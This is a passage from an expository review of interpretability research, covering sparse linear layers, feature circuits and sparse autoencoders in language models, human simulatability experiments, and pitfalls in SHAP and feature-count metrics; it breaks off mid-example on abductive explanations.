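In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) selected from the features a network already has, without expanding them first. The last layer of many networks is a linear model that takes a few thousand learned features as input. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, this layer uses about two million weights to combine 2,048 features into scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

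Wong and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged and refitted this layer with an elastic net, as LCEN does in its second fit. They varied the penalty's strength to get models ranging from one with no features to a dense one, then picked the sparsest model whose validation accuracy was within 5 percent of the best. About 20 features per class were enough for ImageNet.

Wong and colleagues also checked whether a short list of features fairly summarizes each model. They kept only the features with the largest weights, ten for images and five for text, and measured accuracy again.

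| Task | Dense layer | Sparse layer | Dense, top features only | Sparse, top features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 72.2% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| Ten types of place | 83.3% | 77.4% | 83.6% | 77.4% |
| Film review sentiment | 91.5% | 90.4% | 53.1% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 82.5% | 55.4% | 82.3% |
| Obscene comments | 80.4% | 77.3% | 50.0% | 72.4% |
| Insults | 72.7% | 77.1% | 50.0% | 75.8% |

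For text, the top five features of the dense layer predict little better than chance, so an explanation that lists them would be misleading. The top five features of the sparse layer account for nearly all of its accuracy. On the ten-place task, however, the dense layer's top ten features were sufficient, and sparsity lowered accuracy by six points. Overall, this is good evidence that selection makes a short explanation faithful to the refitted model, but that explanation may not apply to the original dense network.

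The features still need names, which Wong and colleagues inferred from word clouds and from synthetic images that activate each feature. They tested one such interpretation on Debiased-BERT, a comment classifier trained not to treat mentions of religion or nationality as toxic. The word clouds suggested that it now treated them as evidence against toxicity. As this interpretation predicted, adding the word "christianity" to three toxic comments lowered their scores slightly, from just above 0.5 to between 0.45 and 0.49, which reversed the classification. Wong and colleagues also found that people correctly guessed a sparse model's predictions more often than a dense model's.

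### Circuits in language models

In language models, researchers usually select features by attribution. An early example is *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which studied Pythia-70M, a small language model. The team trained autoencoders throughout the network and wrote each set of activations as the reconstruction plus an error term, so no information was lost. The errors accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

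To see how the model chooses between "is" and "are", they compared inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $g$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of feature $j$ is the change in $g$ when the model processes "The teacher" but feature $j$ takes the value it has for "The teachers". Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so a gradient provides an estimate:

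$$\text{effect}_j \approx \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\,\bigl(z_j^{\text{teachers}} - z_j^{\text{teacher}}\bigr).$$

Marks and colleagues improved the estimate by adding up gradients at ten points between the two values. The features and error terms with large effects, and the connections between them, form a circuit.

Fewer than 100 of these nodes reproduced most of the model's performance on such tasks, while it took about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half. This comparison understates the circuits' size, because each error term counts as one node even though it contains a whole vector of unexplained activity. Removing the error terms from the main pathway severely disrupted the model's performance. The circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated in detail had 86 nodes and reproduced only 21 percent of the model's performance.

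A practical test gave stronger support. A classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly was right only 61.9 percent of the time on balanced data. A person then inspected the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5 percent, and to 93.1 percent after retraining. Removing neurons instead of features gave at most 75.5 percent. The person's reading of the features must have been largely correct for this to work, although the test covered only one task on a small model.

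More recent work uses transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict the output of part of the network instead of reconstructing its activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute directly to several later layers. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) selected features from cross-layer transcoders for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B before trying to interpret them. To score a feature, the method multiplies the change in its activation between two prompts by the gradient at each place the feature writes to, then adds up the results. It keeps the $K$ highest-scoring features for each prompt.

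Selecting features before describing them saves money. A language model can write and check a description for about 2.35 cents per feature, so describing all 524,288 features of the Llama transcoder would cost about $12,300. Describing only the roughly 4,400 features that the selection kept across 2,000 prompts cost about $103.

Scoring features separately can miss those that matter only in combination. PIE therefore has a version that reconsiders features near the cutoff. If $R$ is the share of the model's behaviour that a set of features recovers, the synergy of features $b$ and $c$ is

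$$R(\{b,c\}) - R(\{b\}) - R(\{c\}).$$

The correction moves features with positive synergy up the ranking. For example, it kept a feature that would otherwise have been dropped, which responds to words beginning with J and strengthens a later feature that responds to given names. With $K=50$ on a name-completion task, the correction reduced the KL divergence between the outputs of the selected features and those of the full Llama model from 1.33 to 1.22, where zero means identical outputs. By $K=200$ the correction made no difference.

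Chen, He and Mesgarani report that 100 selected features do as well as about 4,000 random active ones. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, since a Llama prompt activates only about 4,200 features. Matching the selected 100 by keeping the most active features takes between 200 and 400 features on Llama, and between 400 and 800 on Gemma. The selected 100 recover only about 35 to 40 percent of the models' preference for the correct name. Using 800 features raises this to at least 76 percent, but that is too many for a person to read through in practice.

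The study's hypothesis is that task-relevant features are clearer than the rest, but its tables do not test this because they compare only features that the selection methods kept, not random or rejected ones. Clarity measures whether a language model, given only a feature's description, can write new examples that activate it. The only support for the hypothesis is indirect, from a code-documentation task where clarity for the best method on Llama fell from 0.765 at $K=50$ to 0.637 at $K=100$. This suggests that the less relevant features are harder to describe. Marks and colleagues did include random features, and their human raters found features in circuits more interpretable than the random ones.

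### Do the features help a simple classifier?

If an autoencoder finds the concepts that a language model uses, one might expect a classifier built on a few of the autoencoder's features to do well, especially with little data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the autoencoder's features at the last token (a word or part of a word). They selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression with a LASSO-type penalty. This selection method scores each feature separately, so unlike orthogonal least squares, it can select many near-duplicates.

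Kantamneni and colleagues compared the autoencoder with five standard methods that used the original activations, including logistic regression and XGBoost. With so many methods, some would win on the test data by luck, so they imagined an analyst who picks the best method for each task on validation data. They then tested whether adding the autoencoder to the choices improved the analyst's test results. The analyst picked it for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result became slightly worse. Adding it also gave no meaningful improvement with few training samples or unbalanced classes. Validation data are unreliable when labels are wrong, so for that case they compared the autoencoder directly with logistic regression and found no advantage.

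The autoencoder features also generalised less well to test data that differed from the training data. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English prompts but only 0.64 in French ones. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limit.

An earlier study that took each autoencoder feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text found a small advantage for these features. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which the autoencoder outperformed competing methods rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. But the competing methods still used only the last token. When they could also combine information from the whole text, the share fell to 8.7 percent.

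The features did help find faults in the data. One feature separated human from AI-written text by responding to punctuation, since the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Another revealed that many sentences in a grammar data set had wrong labels, and it classified those sentences better than ordinary logistic regression did. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find both problems by inspecting logistic regression.

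Gallifant and colleagues reported a positive result in 2025 that seems to contradict these findings. They used all the features, reduced each to on or off, and beat their baselines on safety-related tasks, but those baselines used only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, argues that the two results are compatible because the studies differ in their features, classifiers, baselines and methods of combining tokens. It calls for a study that holds the model, data and tuning effort fixed and varies one choice at a time.

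*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes some of the necessary controls. It selects 1, 20 or 100 features by their mutual information with the class and compares the resulting classifiers with one that uses the full activations and one that uses 20 random active features.

Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a model's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage. The features come from the same activations that the competing methods use, so they contain no extra information. The results are therefore more direct evidence against using autoencoders to improve predictions than against the claim that their features are meaningful.

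### Random networks and random features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about meaning in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

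In many settings, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as descriptions of features from trained networks, particularly in the larger models. Scores fell almost to chance in a control that replaced each word's input vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared, so the test was not simply too easy.

Features in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few specific words. A random network still gives the same word a similar representation each time, so an autoencoder can find a "feature" for that word and a language model can describe it accurately. The description fits the text but does not show what the network has learned. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, a difference the scores did not capture. Heap and colleagues also mention earlier work on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful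 structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language may be unusual because its concepts are already sparse in the text.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder's weights. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move as long as their cosine similarity with the starting values stayed at 0.8 or above. The restricted autoencoders came close to normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on classification from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

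The soft-frozen version's good scores may reflect partial learning, because a similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to raise its similarity with an unrelated target from 0 to 0.6. Even so, these results show that the usual scores do not distinguish a well-learned feature from a roughly placed one.

XNNTab has not been tested this way. Its rule learner might well find rules for an untrained network too, because units with random weights also respond most strongly to particular regions of the input. Comparing the rules from trained and untrained networks would show how much of an explanation comes from the network's training.

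Korznikov and colleagues also ran a simulation with known features. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions, while TopK found 99.9 percent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK found 43 percent and the other designs between 7 and 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. As with the quadratic fit to Kepler's law, a model could reconstruct the data well without recovering the correct components.

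This simulation may be harder than some real cases. By Wainwright's formula, the LASSO would need about 344 measurements to identify 20 active features among 3,200, even if all the directions were known, and each sample supplies only 100. For Gemma-2-2B, with 80 active features among 73,728, the formula gives about 1,870 measurements, fewer than the layer's 2,304 dimensions. With 160 active features, a setting that Korznikov and colleagues also used, it gives about 3,750, more than the layer has. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes random directions and coefficients of either sign, but they suggest that an autoencoder with fewer active features has a better chance of identifying the right ones.

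## Experiments with people

Several research teams have tested simulatability directly by showing people a model and asking them to predict its output. Most participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rather than the doctors or engineers who might use such models at work.

### Guessing what a price model will predict

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 people and registered their main hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including the number of bathrooms, the floor area and the distance to the subway. The model used either all eight or only two of them. In the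 "clear" versions participants saw the coefficients, and in the "black-box" versions they saw only the predictions. The two-input model was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000 .$$

The eight-input model had the same intercept as the other model and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, and both explained 82 percent of the variance in prices. For the main test, the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two models predicted the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Differences in behaviour between the groups therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

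The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

Compared with seeing no coefficients, seeing two helped people guess the model's predictions, but seeing eight made it harder. The group with the clear two-input model guessed best. The reported test statistics imply that its average error was about 0.8 standard deviations lower than that of the black-box groups, which is a large effect. The group with the clear eight-input model did worst, with an error about 0.3 standard deviations higher than that of the black-box groups. The eight-coefficient result comes from an unplanned analysis, but it appeared again in a second experiment, in which 750 new participants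 saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

This is good evidence that a short, visible equation is easier to simulate. It supports the first stage of SAFE-IML, which produces such an equation, more than the second-stage network, which is closer to a black box with few inputs. But the price models had no derived features. Multiplying the number of bathrooms by $350,000 is simple arithmetic, and a term such as bathrooms times floor area would have made the task harder.

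### Relying on the model and catching its mistakes

People who could simulate the model did not use it better. On ordinary apartments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in how closely participants followed the clear two-input model and the black-box eight-input model. Participants would have made smaller errors by following the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were. Having any model reduced people's errors by about one standard deviation, far more than any change in its presentation. In the first experiment, participants said they trusted the clear two-input model slightly more (by 0.25 on a five-point scale) but did not follow it more closely. The difference in stated trust was not significant in the second experiment.

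A third experiment measured reliance in another way. Participants first estimated every price without help, then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. If $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction, the weight of advice is

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|} .$$

Someone who revises an estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1 million has a weight of 0.5, because the estimate moved halfway to the prediction. The weights again did not differ significantly between the clear two-input model and the black-box eight-input model. Labelling the black-box model as a human expert made no difference either.

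The researchers also tested whether transparency helps people notice a bad prediction. They made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model predicts a price of about $1.5 million because each bathroom adds $350,000. With one bathroom, the prediction would be about $0.8 million. The bathroom coefficient gives readers enough information to spot the problem, but participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who did not. The last column converts the reported test statistics into standard deviations, and larger numbers mean more harm from transparency.

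| Experiment | Participants | Difference from the first experiment | Harm from transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Lower prices | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate comes first | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's output | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | Same, plus a warning about the apartment | 0.00 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice that the apartment was odd. The third experiment fits this explanation, because participants looked at each apartment before they saw the model. In the fourth, a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the harm disappeared. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning reduced the harm from about 0.35 standard deviations to 0.16, which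 was not statistically significant. The harm was therefore modest and depended on the design of the task.

Transparency did help the researchers, who designed the trap by reading the equation and noticing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. A short equation may therefore help a modeller find faults even if it doesn't help a lay user estimate a series of prices.

### Explanations that use pairs

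The most direct test of derived features used SPAM, the additive model that includes every product of inputs. Dubey and colleagues applied it to attributes, such as brown legs or a buff neck, that a separate network had extracted from bird photographs. Each explanation listed the seven terms, either single attributes or pairs, that contributed most to a prediction.

Participants first studied eight photographs with their explanations, four for each of two species. They then saw five new explanations without the photographs and chose which species the model had predicted. Each experiment had 150 participants and took about three minutes.

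| Model and explanation | Terms | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| SPAM | Single attributes and pairs | 71% |
| Logistic regression | Single attributes | 67% |
| Neural network explained by LIME | Single attributes | 65% |
| Random guessing | – | 50% |

The comparison with LIME does not isolate the effect of pairs, because LIME also differs in only approximating the network it explains, while SPAM's terms are part of the model. Logistic regression is the better comparison, and SPAM's advantage over it is 4 points. Dubey and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.038 for this advantage, but their test statistic of 1.666 corresponds to about 0.048. A two-sided test, which also allows for pairs making explanations worse, would give about 0.10, so the evidence that pairs helped is weak.

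All three accuracies are probably higher than a typical reader would achieve. Dubey and colleagues excluded everyone who got the first question wrong and averaged the remaining four answers. This removed careless participants, but also some whom the explanation had failed to help. If half of the participants scored 90 percent and the rest scored 50 percent by guessing, the true average would be 70 percent, but the average after exclusions would be about 76. The rule would also exclude more participants who saw a poor explanation than participants who saw a good one. In addition, participants in the three conditions were predicting the outputs of different classifiers.

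Dubey and colleagues also tested whether SPAM's explanations helped readers because they showed more attributes, rather than because they paired them. On average, 3.1 of SPAM's seven terms were pairs, so its readers saw about ten attributes, while readers of the other explanations saw seven. When the researchers varied the number of terms for SPAM and LIME, accuracy was highest at seven terms for both methods and fell when the explanations got longer, so extra attributes do not seem to help by themselves.

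That makes the objection less likely to hold but doesn't rule it out. A longer LIME explanation has extra lines for attributes that matter less to the prediction, while a pair puts two attributes on one line. Dubey and colleagues also did not vary the length of the logistic regression explanations, which are the closer comparison. They could have isolated the effect of pairing by showing another group all the attributes from SPAM's terms without indicating which ones belonged together.

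The task was also easier than guessing a price. An explanation of a prediction already contains information about the answer, so participants could match it to the explanations they had studied without calculating anything. The species in each pair were also very different, such as a western gull and a purple finch, or a Baltimore oriole and a Pacific loon.

Bird attributes suit derived features unusually well. Each one is either present or absent, so a pair roughly means that both are present, and a reader can picture a bird with brown legs and a buff neck. Readers cannot picture the product of creatinine and GGT, which the Sheffield group's hepatitis model selected, in the same way. Isaac Lage and colleagues reported in 2019 that newly defined concepts in an explanation affected people's performance more than repeated variables did. A product of two blood measurements is a new concept for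 most readers, so it may take more effort to understand than its single line on a chart suggests. Alexandra Zytek and colleagues argued in 2022, from experience with applied projects, that even a regression model can be impossible to understand if its features are. This is not experimental evidence, but it concerns the kind of user whom most of these studies leave out.

### Five features from a sparse layer

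Wong and colleagues tested sparse selection without feature expansion. They compared an image classifier's ordinary final layer with a sparse one that used the same learned features. Each task concerned one class, such as "quill", but participants did not know its name. They saw five features that the layer used for the class, each shown as a synthetic image that activates the feature strongly, with a number for its importance. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for the class.

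Wong and colleagues created 1,000 tasks for each layer, covering 100 classes, and gave every task to five people. They combined the answers by majority vote, giving more weight to confident answers. Random guessing would be right in a third of the tasks.

| Tasks | Sparse layer | Dense layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.0% | 35.6% |
| Correct photograph shows the class | 72.2% | 44.0% |
| Correct photograph shows something else | 57.3% | 30.6% |

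The margin of error for the top row is about 3 points, so the advantage of the sparse layer is well beyond chance. The bottom row covers tasks in which the model favoured a photograph of a different kind of object. People who saw the sparse layer's features still predicted the model's choice more often than not in these tasks, so they were learning something about the model as well as recognising objects.

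The size of the gap depends partly on how Wong and colleagues chose the five features, which they drew at random from all those with more than 5 percent of the largest weight. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so five were a reasonable sample. The dense layer used all 2,048, and five drawn at random from its many candidates may explain little of its decision. Its five strongest features might have given people a better chance, although the earlier accuracy tests suggest that even those would often have been a poor summary.

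The percentages also describe groups of up to five people, and one person working alone would probably do worse. The classifier was trained adversarially, which makes a network resistant to small changes in its input and tends to give clearer feature images. With an ordinary network, both layers might have been harder to read. The sparse layer was easier to simulate but less accurate, classifying about 58 percent of photographs correctly, compared with about 61 percent for the dense one.

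### Choosing the better of two models

A person may want to know which of two models to trust without needing to predict what either will do. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to choose between models that predict the price of Airbnb listings. Each participant made ten comparisons. For each one, they saw both models' predictions for one listing, the error of each prediction, and a bar chart of feature importance for each model, then said which model would be more accurate on new listings.

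The researchers trained one model on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, then measured the accuracy of both on new listings in New York. They varied the number of bars from 1 to 19 between comparisons. Each participant saw one type of explanation throughout: the coefficients of a ridge regression, the coefficients of a LASSO, SHAP values for a more complex model, or random numbers as a placebo. Half of the participants saw models with 19 numerical inputs, and the rest saw models with eight additional inputs, most of them categories such as room type. The table gives the percentage of correct choices and, in brackets, the difference in test score between the two models.

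| Explanation | 19 inputs | 27 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 (0.01) | 46.7 (0.14) |
| LASSO | 54.1 (0.01) | 54.3 (0.15) |
| SHAP | 52.6 (0.20) | 69.5 (0.36) |

People whose charts showed random numbers were right in 60.2 percent of the comparisons with 27 inputs. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy gives the right answer for six of the ten listings in this condition and five of the ten in the other, which matches both results. A study that compares accuracy only with random guessing can therefore overstate the value of an explanation. SHAP's 69.5 percent is 19.5 points better than guessing but only about 9 points better than the random-number placebo.

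The gap in test score between the two models varied across conditions, which complicates the comparison between types of explanation. With 19 inputs, the two ridge models were almost equally accurate, and so were the two LASSO models, so no explanation could reasonably have helped people to tell them apart. SHAP did best in the condition with the largest gap, which may have been the easiest. The gaps do not fully explain the results, though, because people did worse than guessing with ridge regression and 27 inputs, where the two models clearly differed in score.

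Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features shown affected people's choices. Their logistic regression estimates the effect at 0.02 on the log-odds scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If this is the effect of each additional bar, a person who is right half the time with one bar would be right 59 percent of the time with 19, with an interval from 37 to 75 percent. The data are therefore compatible with either substantial benefit or substantial harm from longer charts. The regression also allows the effect to differ between types of explanation and data, so the estimate may apply to only one combination.

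The result does not contradict the experiments with apartment prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues changed the number of inputs in the model, whereas Dinu and colleagues changed only the number of bars on the chart. A chart with few bars may omit most of the inputs of a large model. Predicting a model's output and judging its accuracy are also different skills, so a person may have one without the other. Differences between individual listings affected the answers more than nearly any feature of the explanations, so a study with only a few examples could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about a method.

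### Rating features and acting on them

Researchers often ask people to rate how interpretable the features inside language models are. Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the features of sparse autoencoders and the network's neurons. The raters found the features significantly more interpretable than the neurons. They also found circuit features more interpretable than random ones. These results support both expansion and selection for work inside a trained network. But ratings record impressions, so a rater can find a feature clear and still be wrong about what it does.

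The experiment with professors and nurses was a stricter test because a wrong interpretation would have consequences. The circuit of the biased classifier contained 67 features. Marks and colleagues inspected each one and judged that 55 were unrelated to profession, including some that promote language associated with women. After they removed these 55, the classifier's output predicted gender with 54.0 percent accuracy, down from 87.4 percent and close to the 50 percent of random guessing.

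They also compared their own choice of features with an automatic one, which had more information because it used balanced data with gender labels. It picked the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing either set gave the same accuracy on professions. On the classifier's worst combination of gender and profession, accuracy was 76.0 percent with the human choice and 62.9 percent with the automatic one. They tried to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

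However, the researchers who developed the method interpreted the features themselves. People without that background might have removed the wrong features.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these five studies explained the same network to the same readers with and without expansion and then tested their understanding. The price models had no derived features, and the bird study changed the model together with the explanation. Wong and colleagues selected from features the network already had. Marks and colleagues came closest, because their raters judged autoencoder features and neurons from the same network, but they didn't test whether the raters could predict what the network would do.

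SAFE-IML would be easy to test in this way. Its second-stage network takes derived features as inputs, but each of those is a fixed function of the original inputs, so the network as a whole is too. SHAP can therefore explain the same prediction in terms of either. In Wei's second simulation the two explanations would even be equally long, because the six selected terms involve exactly six original inputs:

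| Bars with expansion | Bars without expansion |
|---|---|
| $x_2,\ x_8,\ x_{20},\ x_{13}^2,\ x_{20}x_{21},\ x_2x_5^2$ | $x_2,\ x_5,\ x_8,\ x_{13},\ x_{20},\ x_{21}$ |

Each participant could see both kinds of chart in random order, for different examples, and then predict the network's output for new input values. A question about what happens when $x_{21}$ rises would be particularly informative. Only the chart with expansion shows that $x_{21}$ acts together with $x_{20}$, but the reader has to work with a product to use this. Another group could see the first-stage equation with its coefficients and no network. Judging by the results on apartment prices, this group might do best, which would mean that the second stage makes the model harder to simulate.

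Going by Dubey and colleagues' test statistic, such an experiment would need about 420 people per group, nearly three times as many as they recruited, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as theirs. Fewer might be enough if everyone saw both kinds of chart instead of being split into separate groups. The inputs would also need real names, since people have no prior expectation of what $x_2x_5^2$ should do. With the hepatitis data, for example, clinicians could try to predict the model's output from creatinine and GGT separately, and then from their product.

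## Why interpretability gains are hard to measure

Experiments with readers take time and money, so most papers on feature selection use measures that are easier to compute. They count features, compare one importance score with another, or retrain a model on the selected features and measure its accuracy. Any of these measures can improve even if readers don't understand the model any better.

### Counting features

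On the diesel data, Seber and Braatz report that LCEN used about eight times fewer features than the elastic net, with 36 wavelengths instead of 299. They count original inputs, and LCEN may use each wavelength in several terms, while the elastic net gives each one a single coefficient. LCEN's equation therefore might not be eight times shorter.

A model can have more inputs than terms, or more terms than inputs. LCEN's law for stars, $L = R^2T^4$, has two inputs and one term, while the quartic that Seber and Braatz used as a test has one input and four terms.

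A model may also use only some of its features for a given prediction. *Minimal Data, Maximum Clarity* (Rayegan and Menzies, 2025) describes EZR, a method that searches for good software settings and summarises what it finds in a small decision tree. In an example about planning software projects, the same tree can be described by three numbers: the data have 17 inputs, the tree uses nine, and the prediction for one project depends on six. The path for that project has eight conditions because team cohesion appears in three of them.

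The count that matters depends on the reader's task. Lipton separates a model's total size from the work needed for one prediction, and notes that in a decision tree the size can grow much faster than the work. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 splits, but each prediction passes through only ten. Someone checking one decision needs to read those ten, while an auditor looking for unfair rules may need to read the whole tree.

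For SAFE-IML, even an unambiguous count of coefficients leaves out the hidden layers. The first-stage equation in Wei's second experiment has six coefficients, whereas a network with the same six inputs and two hidden layers of ten units each has 191 weights and biases.

### When SHAP and ERR agree

Wei calls the SHAP rankings "perfectly consistent" with the error reduction ratios in both experiments. In the first, they had to agree because the inputs were independent and equally spread, but equal spread is not essential. Suppose that the network has learned the equation $\hat y = \sum_k \theta_k z_k$, and that the terms are independent and average zero. The SHAP value of term $k$ is then $\phi_k = \theta_k z_k$, so its average size is $|\theta_k|\,E|z_k|$. The ERR of the same term is $\theta_k^2E[z_k^2]/E[y^2]$. If all the terms have distributions of the same shape, $E|z_k|$ is the same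 multiple $c$ of the standard deviation for each of them, and

$$\mathrm{ERR}_k = \frac{\bigl(E|\phi_k|\bigr)^2}{c^2\,E[y^2]} .$$

The two measures therefore rank the terms in the same order, even if some terms vary more than others.

The second experiment is a slightly harder test because its terms have different shapes and two of them are related. The last column below applies the rule for linear models to Wei's fitted coefficients, averaged over the input distribution.

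| Term | Reported ERR | Expected average size of SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_{20}$ | 72.44% | 1.01 |
| $x_8$ | 11.28% | 0.50 |
| $x_{13}^2$ | 6.64% | 0.24 |
| $x_2x_5^2$ | 4.49% | 0.15 |
| $x_{20}x_{21}$ | 4.29% | 0.23 |
| $x_2$ | 0.22% | 0.09 |

Wei reports that the network's predictions were almost identical to those of the first-stage equation. If the network behaves like that equation, the two measures should disagree about $x_2x_5^2$ and $x_{20}x_{21}$. The claim of perfect consistency may refer to the order of the terms in the paper, which lists $x_{20}x_{21}$ before $x_2x_5^2$.

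The disagreement arises because $x_2x_5^2$ also gets credit for what it shares with $x_2$. If the product enters first, the expected ERR, calculated from the true equation, is 5.1 percent for the product and 0.3 percent for $x_2$. If $x_2$ enters first, the expected ERR is 1.3 percent for the product and 4.1 percent for $x_2$. The importance of $x_2$ changes about sixteenfold with the order of selection, although the final equation is the same.

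Stronger dependence produces larger disagreements. In the eight-row table, $x_3$ has an ERR of 91.6 percent but a final coefficient of zero, so its SHAP value under the rule for linear models is also zero.

Agreement between the two scores is a rough check that the second-stage network learned much the same relation as the first stage, but it can miss serious faults. In Wei's first experiment, the two rankings agreed even though the network had memorised the noise in its training data.

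### Shapley values for terms and for inputs

Feature expansion raises a further problem, because SHAP can divide the same prediction among either the terms or the original inputs. Take the part of Wei's second equation that contains $x_2$ and $x_5$,

$$f = 0.9158\,x_2x_5^2 + 0.1843\,x_2 ,$$

at $x_2 = 0.5$ and $x_5 = 0.8$. Both inputs are independent and uniform on $(-1,1)$, so $f$ and each of its terms average zero. The value to explain is

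$$0.9158 \times 0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.1843 \times 0.5 = 0.293 + 0.092 = 0.385 .$$

With the terms as features, $f$ is linear, and the rule for linear models assigns 0.293 to $x_2x_5^2$ and 0.092 to $x_2$.

With the original inputs as features, the calculation needs the average of $f$ when only one input is known. Knowing only $x_5$ gives an average of 0, because $x_2$ averages zero and multiplies everything. Knowing only $x_2$ replaces $x_5^2$ with its average, $\tfrac13$, which gives

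$$0.9158 \times 0.5 \times \tfrac13 + 0.092 = 0.245 .$$

Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can become known gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\phi_{x_2} &= \tfrac12(0.245 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.385 - 0) = 0.315,\\
\phi_{x_5} &= \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.385 - 0.245) = 0.070 .
\end{aligned}$$

Both pairs add up to 0.385. The values for terms show how much each part of the equation adds to the prediction, which helps a reader check the equation or see that $x_2$ and $x_5$ interact. The values for inputs show how far each measurement moves the prediction from its average, which is more useful for deciding which measurements matter. A chart bar labeled "$x_2$" could show 0.092 or 0.315, depending on which set of features the analyst chose.

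The values for terms are not enough to recover the values for inputs. Splitting the product's credit evenly between its two inputs would give totals of 0.239 for $x_2$ and 0.147 for $x_5$, which overstates $x_5$ by a factor of two. The correct split of the product gives 0.223 to $x_2$ and 0.070 to $x_5$. The split is uneven because $x_5^2$ is never negative, so knowing $x_2$ alone determines the product's sign and part of its expected size.

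An input's bar also does not show how much the prediction would change if that input changed. Reducing $x_5$ from 0.8 to 0 lowers $f$ by 0.293, about four times the 0.070 on the chart. At $x_5 = 0$, the product's bar is zero, while the bar for $x_5$ is $-0.076$ because the prediction is lower than it would be for a typical $x_5$.

Even the values for terms depend on whether the calculation accounts for the dependence between $x_2$ and $x_2x_5^2$. The rule for linear models ignores this dependence, and including it changes the values to 0.275 for the product and 0.111 for $x_2$. A paper that reports SHAP values for derived features should therefore state which features it used and how it averaged over the unknown ones.

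### The dispute over Shapley values

Wei also cites a more basic objection to SHAP. Huang and Marques-Silva argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that Shapley values can rank a feature with no bearing on a prediction above one that determines it. According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), most earlier criticism concerned software that only approximates Shapley values. The new objection also applies to the exact values.

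Under a definition from logic, an input is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other inputs are, and from which no input can be removed without losing that guarantee. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with only two inputs.

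| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

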